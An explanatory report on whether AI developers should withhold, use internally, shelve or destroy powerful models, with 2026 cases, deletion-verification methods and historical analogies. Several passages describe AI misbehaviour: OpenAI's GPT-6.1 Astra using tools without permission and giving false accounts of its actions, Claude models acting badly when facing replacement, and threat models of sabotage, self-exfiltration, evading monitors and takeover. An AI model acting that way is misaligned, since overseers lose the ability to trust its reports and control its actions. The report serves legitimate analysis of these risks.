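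Anthropic replies that many of its partners maintain software that other people use. When Microsoft repairs Windows, every customer can install the repair, so a few hundred partners could protect billions of people. Anthropic chose the June group with this in mind, estimating that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also gave money to people outside the group. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* lists $2.5 million for two open-source security organisations and $1.5 million for the Apache Software Foundation, to help maintainers handle the reports.

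This is a good reply for software that updates itself. It is weaker for programs a company has written for its own use, since nobody else will repair them. When a bank uses Mythos to repair its internal systems, other banks don't benefit. The reply fails for equipment that no longer gets updates, such as old firewalls.

A published patch can put slower users at greater risk for a while, because attackers can study it to find the original flaw. IT Brew's *How CISOs can prepare for a new wave of AI-discovered software vulnerabilities* (2026) cites research by Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, which found that some attackers start scanning for vulnerable systems within 15 minutes of a flaw's announcement. Few hospitals can test and install a patch that fast.

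Patching also takes flaws away from people who had already found them and kept them secret. Mint points out that these include the American government, which has long stored such flaws for use against adversaries. If Glasswing succeeds, it could disable many of these cyberweapons, along with those of criminals and rival states.

### Warning without release

Under full non-release, the company has no partners to do this work. If it still uses the model internally, it can search public code and report what it finds, as Anthropic did for open-source projects. A shelved or destroyed system can't find anything more, so defenders have to prepare with other tools, and they will start only if somebody warns them.

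The April announcement prompted advice for people who had no access to Mythos Preview. About a week later, Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) reported on a briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, that listed steps to take immediately, within 45 days and within 90 days. Rich Mogull, the alliance's chief analyst, told IT Brew that companies should list the software they run, patch internet-facing systems first, divide their networks into separate parts and replace equipment that no longer gets updates. According to Anthropic, many organisations outside Glasswing began searching their own code with models already on sale. Nobody has published a count of the companies that followed the advice, so it is hard to say how much protection the warning produced.

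Commey's formula gives a rough estimate of a warning's value. Under full non-release the window has no planned end, so the chance of success is μ / (μ + λS). Suppose defenders who have heard the warning but lack the model need a year on average to finish, while attackers still need four months. Defenders then have a 25% chance of finishing first, about the same as in the earlier example of a two-month window. Without a warning, most of them would never start, and the chance would be close to zero. If the warning also encouraged attackers and cut their average time to three months, defenders would still have a 20% chance. These figures are invented, but they show that a warning can be worth giving even if it helps attackers somewhat, as long as defenders act on it.

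How much a warning gives away depends on how detailed it is. Knowing only that a hacking model exists mainly helps rivals that have not yet chosen what to work on. Announcing that every major operating system contains undiscovered flaws encourages attackers to search for them without telling them where to look. A full description of an unpatched flaw gives attackers nearly everything they need to exploit it.

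Anthropic therefore published details only of flaws that maintainers had already patched. For many others it published a hash, a short code computed from a document describing the flaw. Nobody can practically recover the document from the hash, but anyone who later sees the document can check that it produces the same hash. Once a patch is out, Anthropic can release the document to show that it knew about the flaw when it published the hash. By November its ledger had 7,349 entries. Until Anthropic reveals the details, a hash can't help defenders repair the flaw, and it doesn't show that the flaw is real.

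Delayed disclosure works less well in biology, where a patch may never come. A developer could give DNA suppliers the specifics in confidence and tell the public only which kinds of help a model can provide. That general warning is enough to justify stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring, which would also be useful in a natural outbreak.

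## Systems kept from the public but used inside the company

A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Claude Mythos on 24 February 2026, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on a blog run by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced it would restrict the model.

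### Building the next model

Unreleased models write code, run experiments and generate training data, and much of this work goes into later models. A model that no outsider can use may therefore affect every product the company sells afterwards.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines an internally deployed model as any model that does privileged tasks inside a laboratory, even if outsiders can use it too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) also counts a public model as internally deployed if the staff version has stronger abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters.

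METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much Anthropic's own models speed up the company's research, and published the results on 5 November 2026. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused this acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

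In METR's informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a twofold acceleration, so the staff were probably overestimating, or the gains came mostly in tasks that do little to improve the next model. METR found that people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but it saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

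These gains came from three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October.

### Anthropic's Model 2

Anthropic disclosed Model 2 on 14 August in its *Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's staff used the model "heavily" for coding, data generation and long tasks, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains without intending to release them. It gave no safety reason for keeping the model internal. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the model might be too specialised in internal work to sell, too dangerous to release, or too useful to rivals.

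Model 2 was only slightly stronger than Mythos 5 overall, scoring 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's combined index, a gain thezvi equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If that test is sound, outsiders who judge a company by its models' general scores could miss a large improvement in its ability to build new models.

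Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, which roughly means a model acting in ways its makers would consider clearly wrong. It called the risk of catastrophic harm "very low" in February and "low" in August, and later explained that the change reflected greater uncertainty after incidents in its hacking tests. The new rating covers Mythos 5 and also Model 2, a model the public could not use.

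The company considered eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. Six of them could start inside the company, without any customers:

- doing deliberately poor work across safety research
- undermining particular safety projects
- leaving hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers
- running on the company's own computers without permission

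The other two are undermining research at other AI developers and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic judges that outside use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm of this kind. If so, withholding a model from the public removes the smaller part of the danger from misalignment. This comparison does not cover misuse by people, where outside users matter much more.

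Outsiders have checked the assessment only lightly. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's report alone. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The three reviewers work with METR, which questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

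Anthropic was less sure of its estimate of how far AI had sped up its research, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in its models. It expected automated research to become a concern once progress was twice as fast as before AI began to help. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company did not think it had reached that point. Less than three months later, METR estimated the pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a margin of error that includes 2. The company may therefore have reached its own threshold for concern with models that no one outside it could use.

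### Why checks at release may come too late

Many safety policies concentrate on the moment of release. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this is the wrong moment for preventing an AI takeover, in which a system seizes control for its own ends or for a few people. The argument starts from a repeating cycle:

1. A company gives a new model to its staff but not to the public. The model can do AI research by itself.
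2. The company uses it to build a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor is able and inclined to take over, it does so. Otherwise the company uses it for research, and the cycle begins again.

Testing the successor just before release may be too late to prevent the takeover in the third step, because the successor's goals depend on the model that built it in the second. If that model was misaligned, or secretly loyal to a few people, it could have given the successor the same goals. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be capable enough to hide the problem.

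A company could still try to keep the successor internal forever, but the author doubts this would work. The successor might pass the tests by pretending to be safe, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition and the system's usefulness would push the company to release it anyway. The successor might also escape, or another group might steal its weights and release them.

The first half of this argument is a good reason to inspect a model before it does research, and to watch that research closely. It is not in itself a reason to release the model. If Anthropic had released Mythos in February, its staff would still have used Mythos to build later models. The argument also applies most strongly to a model that does nearly all the research by itself, but METR found that Anthropic's models had not reached that point by November.

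The argument for release is that outsiders with access to the model, or knowledge of it, could study its faults, use it in safety research, and see how fast AI was improving. The author thinks sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides only some of these benefits, because broad public use reveals more about what a model can do.

A wide gap between internal and public models also becomes more misleading as progress speeds up. If the public always sees a company's models six months late and the pace of progress doubles, the public models will trail the internal ones by what used to be a year of progress.

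In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that in 2026 the public models alone left room to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its usual rate. The internal models' scores made that argument hard to maintain, but people learned the scores from METR's report rather than from a release of the models. A company can correct much of the public's ignorance by publishing test results, though it may not publish all of them.

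Anthropic removed many details from METR's public report. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, acknowledged in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster.

### The recommendation and its costs

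The author tentatively recommends against delaying a public release without also slowing development and internal use. The best policy for models that can do all or nearly all AI research by themselves would be to release them before using them for research inside the company. A model that is too dangerous both to release and to use internally might be too dangerous to train.

An obvious objection is that delay reduces misuse. The author thinks it probably does in the near term, once models can pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Over roughly one to five years the effect is unclear, because early releases teach people about the risks and let more defenders prepare. In the longer term, the worst dangers may come from technologies that far more capable AI systems invent. The author thinks the outcome will then depend on how well society has managed the whole transition, which delays probably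 make harder.

This reasoning is weakest for biology. The author concedes that defenders are probably worse off there than in hacking, but notes that a company can make its model refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting most defenders. But when a company can't make those refusals reliable, a few months of delay could prevent deaths, while the benefits of an informed public are harder to predict.

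Release can also speed up rivals. Other companies can distil a public model or use it in their own research, which shortens the time until everyone has more dangerous systems and narrows the leading company's advantage. The author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of release but guesses that the benefits are larger. A company could reduce this downside by blocking requests for help with advanced AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do.

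Nobody has measured either side of this tradeoff. One author thought Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. That is a higher bar for withholding a model than Anthropic had in mind in April, when it worried about attacks on ordinary software.

### Power over other people

The holder of a withheld model can use it against others. A company with the only model that can break into most computers could read a competitor's plans or a regulator's messages. A government with such a model could do the same to its opponents. There is no public evidence that an AI company has used a withheld model in this way.

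Stix and colleagues treat concentration of power as a separate danger from loss of control, because it can occur even if the model does exactly what its owners want. They worry that a company could automate its research and pull far ahead without outsiders noticing. Courts, competitors and voters couldn't restrain that advantage because they wouldn't know about it.

Tom Davidson and colleagues explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) why such an advantage could be more dangerous than earlier ones. Anyone who wanted to seize a country has always needed soldiers, officials and other helpers, who could stop the attempt if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do their work, a few people with exclusive access to those systems might no longer need anyone else's consent.

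The AI Futures post gives the same worry as one reason for release. It argues that a takeover on behalf of a small group would proceed much like a takeover by a misaligned system, and that public release would give more people access to the best models. The company would still have an advantage, because it would own the weights and most of the chips and could keep a stronger version for itself. Release would also help hostile governments.

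Competition provides some protection against a monopoly even when a company doesn't release its model. OpenAI had a model close to Mythos Preview within weeks of the April announcement, so Anthropic was not the only holder of such abilities for long. The same fast reproduction makes withholding a poor defence against misuse. Competition would stop protecting against a monopoly if one company's models sped up its research so much that nobody else could catch up.

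### Supervising a small circle

In 2026, models that AI companies were testing internally reached other organisations' computer systems, so keeping a model internal does not confine its effects to the company. Anthropic's spokesperson warned that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and also told Mills that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models.

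One defense of internal use is that the company can limit or stop it. The company knows who its employees are, can record everything they do with the model, and can take away their access within minutes. A few thousand employees should be easier to supervise than millions of customers. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally and has automated systems look through records afterwards. It also blocks some actions in advance, for example by isolating tests from other computers.

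Restricting a system to internal use works only if the company supervises everyone with access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic did not run its filters against help with biological weapons on its contractors' conversations, which averaged about 400,000 a day. The contractors were a far smaller group than the public, but a safeguard the company had built for the public did not cover them.

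The company also has to supervise the models themselves. A single employee can set many copies of a model to work, and nobody can read everything they produce, so the company relies on other AI systems to flag suspicious behaviour. If a monitor has a chance d of catching each harmful attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n attempts is

1 − (1 − d)^n

A monitor that catches only 5% of attempts has a 40% chance of catching at least one of 10 attempts and a 95% chance of catching at least one of 60. Anthropic similarly reasons that a model planning something catastrophic would have to think about it often enough to get caught. But if the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of attempt, repeated attempts of that kind don't make detection more likely.

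thezvi objects that dangerous behaviour might look like minor faults that the company already sees and tolerates. He also points out that Anthropic noticed its own incidents only in a large review of past tests, which it began after OpenAI's troubles. Good records helped in the end, but they did not stop the models at the time.

A company must then be willing to stop using a model when it finds a problem. The company gives up more by stopping as the model becomes more useful, particularly if competitors keep going. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work. This is some evidence that a company will accept delays, though the spokesperson didn't say how long this one lasted.

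A company also has to stop using a model early enough. If it switches the model off, or even deletes the weights, the code and training data the model has already produced remain in use, and later models may have learned from them. To undo the model's influence, the company would need to know which code and data came from it and be prepared to discard them.

### What the law requires

Three laws passed in California, New York and the European Union apply at least partly to internal use. They mostly require plans and reports.

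| Law | Start | Main duties on internal use |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a plan, send the state summaries of risk assessments, report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar plans and reports |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce major risks, mainly for models the company puts on the EU market |

SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 calculations. They must publish a plan for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

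SB 53 also requires companies to publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it to the public, covering their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A company that keeps a model internal does not have to publish this report. The AI Futures post therefore lists SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that could widen the gap between internal and public models, but leaves out SB 53's separate duties on internal use.

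The EU AI Act is less clear about internal use. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce major risks, including those that arise during development. But these duties generally begin when the company puts a model on the EU market, and the Act's preamble makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. The exception would cover a model that helps staff tidy their notes, but might not cover one that writes the training data for a product sold in Europe.

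None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before using a new model internally, or sets a level of ability at which it must stop. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published plan, so the law's effect depends largely on what the company puts in that plan. According to thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, claims that the plan it wrote to comply with the law contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic could use a model like Model 2 internally as heavily as it liked without breaking that plan.

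## Shelving and destroying a system

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization or for how it told users about its work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, adds that in internal tests the model used outside tools without asking permission and gave testers a false account of its actions.

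Jain described a trade-off in which a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often than earlier models.

OpenAI objected to how the model behaved, whereas Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it. A developer can hope to correct bad behaviour with more training, so it has a reason to keep the model. Engadget reports that OpenAI will look for the cause of the faults and use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* says only that OpenAI hopes to do this. A base model is the result of the first long stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI therefore kept the base model and scrapped the product of the later stages, which turn a base model into an assistant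 that follows instructions.

Nearly two months later, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not mention which base model it uses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own tests, which found that the new model behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most measures but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, so OpenAI had not fully solved that problem.

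By shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI gave up one product launch but kept nearly everything it had paid for. If it had destroyed the model along with its base model, it would have had to build any successor on a different base.

### What deletion would have to cover

To destroy a system, a company has to find and delete much more than one set of files.

| What to delete | What someone could do with it otherwise |
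|---|---|
| Final weights, including compressed versions | Run the system immediately |
| Checkpoints, the copies saved during training in case of a crash | Resume training near the end |
| The base model | Repeat only the later stages |
| Backups | Restore any of the above |
| Partners' copies | Run the system outside the company's control |
| Models trained on the system's outputs | Use some of the same abilities under another name |
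| Code and training data | Train the system again without repeating the preparation |
| Records of experiments | Avoid the approaches that failed |

Encryption makes the backups easier to deal with. If a company encrypts every stored copy and then destroys the key, all the copies become unreadable at once, including any it has forgotten. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and destroying the key does not affect a decrypted copy that someone has saved elsewhere.

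The models trained on the system's outputs are the most expensive part to delete. A company that has used a withheld system to write training data may have trained its current products on that data. Deleting the withheld system thoroughly would then mean withdrawing those products from sale.

If a company deleted everything in the table, its staff would still remember how they built the system, and everyone who had heard of it would know that the approach worked.

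### The cost of rebuilding

How much protection deletion gives depends on how much of the original work the team would have to repeat. A project's computing bill includes the final training run, which produces the finished model, and also many experiments, the generation of training data, and models that the company abandons. Suppose a project spends C dollars on computing, and a share f of that goes to the final run. If the cost of the same training falls by a factor of r each year, the same team can rebuild the system t years later for

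f·C / r^t

For example, if a project spent $1 billion on computing, including $200 million on the final run, the team could rebuild the system immediately for $200 million. If efficiency triples in a year, rebuilding it a year later would cost about $67 million.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share f for three companies. The table applies these estimates to the same $1 billion project, with efficiency tripling each year.

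| Share spent on final runs | Rebuild at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% (OpenAI) | $96 million | $32 million | $11 million |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | $123 million | $41 million | $14 million |
| 20% (the example above) | $200 million | $67 million | $22 million |
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | $226 million | $75 million | $25 million |

The 20% in the example is therefore near the top of the range, and rebuilding might cost less. The estimates are rough, though. Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs. About 40% of MiniMax's total came from a single video generator that could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without that product, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

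The OpenAI figure is for 2024 and rests on press reports of documents the company showed to investors. According to those reports, OpenAI was spreading the cost of research computing over "multiple years", at $1 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the research cost at $2 billion and total spending on research and training at $5 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%.

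All three shares also cover a company's research as a whole. Some of the experiments were for later models, so the final run could take a larger share of the money spent on any one system. The figures leave out salaries.

In the example, deleting the weights destroys the result of a $200 million run, but the other $800 million was spent learning how to build the system. That knowledge survives in the code, the data, the records and the memories of the staff. If the company also deleted the code, data and records, and the team had to repeat a quarter of the earlier work, rebuilding would cost $400 million instead of $200 million, so deleting these materials can add as much to the cost as deleting the weights.

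Keeping the base model makes the system cheaper to rebuild. For OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the later training took between 1% and 30% as much computing as the base model. At those rates, a team with a $200 million base model could redo the later stages for $2 million to $60 million. Companies have probably spent proportionally more on the later stages since then, but starting from a saved base model is still likely to be much cheaper than starting from nothing.

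The largest developers could easily afford to rebuild a deleted system. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, so $200 million is about a day and a half of its budget. The delay may matter more than the money. Epoch AI assumed that the final training run for GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model released in early 2025, lasted between 90 and 165 days. A company that deleted a similar system and then wanted it back would have to wait several months and use a large number of chips, while a company that had only shelved the system could start using it the same day. However, deletion would leave no weights for thieves to steal until the system was rebuilt.

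### Forty thousand toxic molecules

A small system can be so easy to rebuild that deleting it achieves almost nothing. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described such a case in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for treatments for rare diseases. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technologies might affect chemical and biological weapons.

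The company's software proposed new molecules and scored them. It normally added points for acting on a chosen target in the body and deducted points for predicted toxicity. For the conference, the researchers reversed the second rule so that the software rewarded toxicity as well. They steered it towards compounds similar to VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents, and ran the software on an office server.

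In less than six hours, the software proposed 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. They included VX and several other known chemical weapons, although none of these agents had been in the training data. The software predicted that some of the new molecules would be more toxic than any publicly known agent.

The researchers made none of the molecules, so nobody knows how many would be as poisonous as the software predicted, or how many a chemist could produce. Someone who wanted to poison people would still need the ingredients, some of which governments control, and the skill to combine them safely.

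Urbina and his colleagues wrote that they could easily erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them." That knowledge was one idea that fits in a sentence. Their software was similar to free programs and the toxicity data was public, so someone who had read their article could repeat the experiment without seeing their files. But nobody can rebuild a large language model from a sentence, so if a developer deletes one, anyone who wants to recreate it must at least pay for a training run.

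### Skills that can be lost

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that dangerous knowledge can disappear. They draw on interviews with American bomb designers, who relied heavily on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. For example, the designers had to judge whether a small change to a design would matter, because their computer programs were not accurate enough to settle this. They learned this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results.

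If that is right, the skill could fade once countries stopped designing and testing bombs and the last designers retired. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this "uninvention". They don't claim it would be permanent. A later generation could develop the skill again, but would need time and would make mistakes. It would have the advantage of knowing that a bomb is possible.

Britain's experience supports them. About 20 scientists from the British team had worked at Los Alamos, and several knew the plutonium bomb in detail. In January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb, but it did not test one until October 1952. Producing plutonium took part of that time, so missing skill was not the only cause of the delay.

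A clearer case came in the 2000s, when the United States needed to make more of a secret warhead material codenamed Fogbank. Government auditors found in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the staff who knew had left. When engineers followed the old process, the material came out wrong. They eventually discovered that it needed an impurity that had been in one of the original ingredients, and that modern cleaning removed it. The first producers did not know the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down.

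Training a large AI model also takes practical skill. When researchers at Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model they published in 2022, hardware failures forced them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. Sometimes the model suddenly got worse, and they had to go back to an earlier checkpoint and change the settings. An experienced team would have known sooner which changes to try.

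But Meta also published its logbook of the run, so other teams could read what had gone wrong and how the researchers responded. AI developers write down much more of their skill than bomb designers do, because the training process is a computer program. Someone with the same code, data and settings can repeat most of it. Practice is also easier, since a team can run hundreds of small experiments in the time needed to prepare one nuclear test.

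MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument also requires everyone to stop. A developer that destroys one model usually goes on training others, so its staff keep their skills, and thousands of people at other companies use similar ones. Uninvention might work for AI if the whole field gave up large training runs for a generation. A single company could plausibly uninvent only an unusual method that a few people understood and nobody else pursued. Even then, the company would have to keep those people from continuing the work elsewhere.

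### Showing others that a system is gone

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons by itself and then given them all up. It had six finished bombs when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Workers took the bombs apart in 1990 and 1991 and melted down the uranium, and the government destroyed most of the technical documents. De Klerk did not tell the public until March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to confirm that nothing was left, without many of the records that might have proved it.

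Three of the agency's officials, Adolf von Baeckmann, Garry Dillon and Demetrius Perricos, explain how inspectors did this in *Nuclear Verification in South Africa* (1995). The inspectors had the enrichment plant's old operating records. Uranium that enters such a plant has to leave as product or waste, so they could calculate how much bomb-grade uranium the plant might have produced and compare that with the amount South Africa declared. The figures did not match at first. After studying the records at length, the inspectors concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. They also interviewed people who had worked on the programme and watched South Africa make its test shafts unusable.

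An inspector could use part of this method on an AI developer. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for months, so records of chip and electricity use could help show whether a company has secretly rebuilt a deleted model. These records would not show whether it has kept a copy. A hidden bomb leaves tens of kilograms of uranium missing from the accounts, but copying a file uses up no material that an inspector could count. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

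Cryptographers have found ways to prove that a particular device has erased its memory. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed one in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for small machines such as sensors. The inspector fills the device's whole memory with random data and then asks the device to prove that it still holds all of it. Random data can't be compressed, so a device has to overwrite its old contents to make room. If a device secretly keeps k bits of the old contents, its chance of giving back all the random data is at most

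2^(−k)

Keeping just 20 bits would leave it with less than one chance in a million of passing.

The proof works only if the device gets no outside help during the test, since it could otherwise store the random data on another machine. The proof also covers only the device the inspector tests. An engineer could copy the weights to a second drive the day before, and the tested device would still pass without outside help.

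Quantum physics makes it possible to prove deletion for some kinds of information. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020) that someone holding an encrypted message in quantum form can prove that they have given up any chance of reading it, because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The method can't certify the deletion of a model that a company has already run on ordinary chips, because the company could have copied the weights.

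Governments have ordered companies to delete AI models, relying on the threat of punishment instead of technical proof of deletion. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition without proper consent. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the pictures and confirm the deletion in a statement under penalty of perjury. In 2023 the FTC ordered the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete face recognition models and to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

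A sworn statement gives an executive a strong reason not to lie, and an employee who knows about a hidden copy can report it. But the FTC was trying to stop companies from profiting from data they had misused, so it did not need to prevent them from building a similar model with properly obtained data. Everalbum could have trained another face recognition system on pictures from customers who agreed. An order to destroy a dangerous model would also need to prohibit rebuilding it, and a single hidden copy would do much more harm than a hidden copy of Everalbum's system.

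### Reasons to keep a dangerous system

A developer that destroys a system can no longer run experiments on it to find out what was wrong. OpenAI plans to investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work and exceeded its permissions. Its researchers can learn something from saved conversations, but they need the weights to test an explanation, for example by retraining the model without the data they suspect and checking whether the fault goes away. If they never find the cause, they may reproduce the fault in a later model.

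A dangerous model can also help people defend against others like it. Researchers could use a model that hides its reasoning to test whether their monitors detect the concealment, or use a hacking model to look for flaws in software. A developer that deleted the model would lose those uses, even if a competitor released an equivalent the next month.

The weights may also be evidence. Investigators of an accident might want to put the model back in the same situation to see whether it repeats what it did. They may need to do this months later, since companies sometimes take that long to discover what their models did. Deletion could also be illegal, because American courts can penalise a party that destroys files it had a duty to preserve for a lawsuit. Florida's attorney general has been suing OpenAI since June 2026, according to Digital Trends.

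Biologists have had a similar argument for decades about whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. After the disease was eradicated, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept the only official stocks. The World Health Assembly, the decision-making body of the World Health Organization, recommended destroying them in June 1999 but then postponed the date so that research on vaccines and drugs could continue. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had built horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they ordered by mail. Because this suggested that a skilled group might be able to rebuild smallpox from its published genetic sequence, it weakened the case for destroying the stocks and strengthened the case for keeping enough knowledge to make vaccines.

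In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of models it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic explained that some users value older models, researchers can still learn from them, and the models might have interests that matter morally. Claude models had also behaved badly in some tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped the commitment would make this less likely.

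The promise appears to cover unreleased systems like Model 2, so Anthropic would have to break the promise to destroy one for safety reasons. Unless it does, the company has to protect the weights from theft for as long as it exists.

A company that stores the weights offline can reduce that risk further by encrypting them and dividing the key among several people. Adi Shamir described a way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). With five shares and a threshold of three, any three holders can reconstruct the key, but two learn nothing about it. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of giving in to bribery or threats, the chance that at least three do is about 0.1%. The company could still decrypt the model to investigate an accident, but no employee could do so alone. The arrangement protects only the encrypted copy, so the company would first have to find and delete all the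 others.

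## What non-release does to research outside the company

Withholding a system is meant to keep attackers from learning how to build one like it. It also keeps scientists from using the system, or a description of it, in their own work.

Scientists outside the company can't check its claims about the system, study the danger closely, or build good defences against it. They may spend years repeating work the company has already done, including experiments it knows will fail. Scientists inside the company lose the credit that published results would have brought them.

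Public-key cryptography shows how non-release can lead to both repeated work and lost credit. James Ellis, who had the idea at GCHQ in 1970, died in November 1997, a few weeks before the agency revealed his and his colleagues' work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who had to rediscover the idea, received the 2015 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour.

A developer can't easily withhold research from attackers without also slowing scientists outside the company, because both groups learn from the same papers. Part of that slowdown is what the company intended when it stopped publishing.

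### GPT-2 and its detectors

OpenAI faced most of these complaints within weeks of withholding GPT-2. In February 2019, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model while refusing academics. The press then ran headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse." OpenAI had published only a short list of possible misuses, with no detailed assessment of the risk, so independent researchers could not judge whether the alarm was justified.

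OpenAI had compared its decision to keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has patched it. EFF replied that no company could patch the public's willingness to believe false news, and that OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. EFF asked OpenAI to give academics full access. It also feared that other private laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish less.

Vanya Cohen, one of the two students who copied GPT-2, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for recognising their own text. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), which introduced the Grover language model, provided evidence for this. It reported that a detector based on Grover recognised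 Grover's articles with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the best detectors based on other models.

OpenAI answered that selected research institutions had access to the full model. According to MIT Technology Review, these partners measured some threats that people had previously only guessed at. For example, researchers at Cornell found that readers took GPT-2's articles for real news nearly as often as articles from the *New York Times*.

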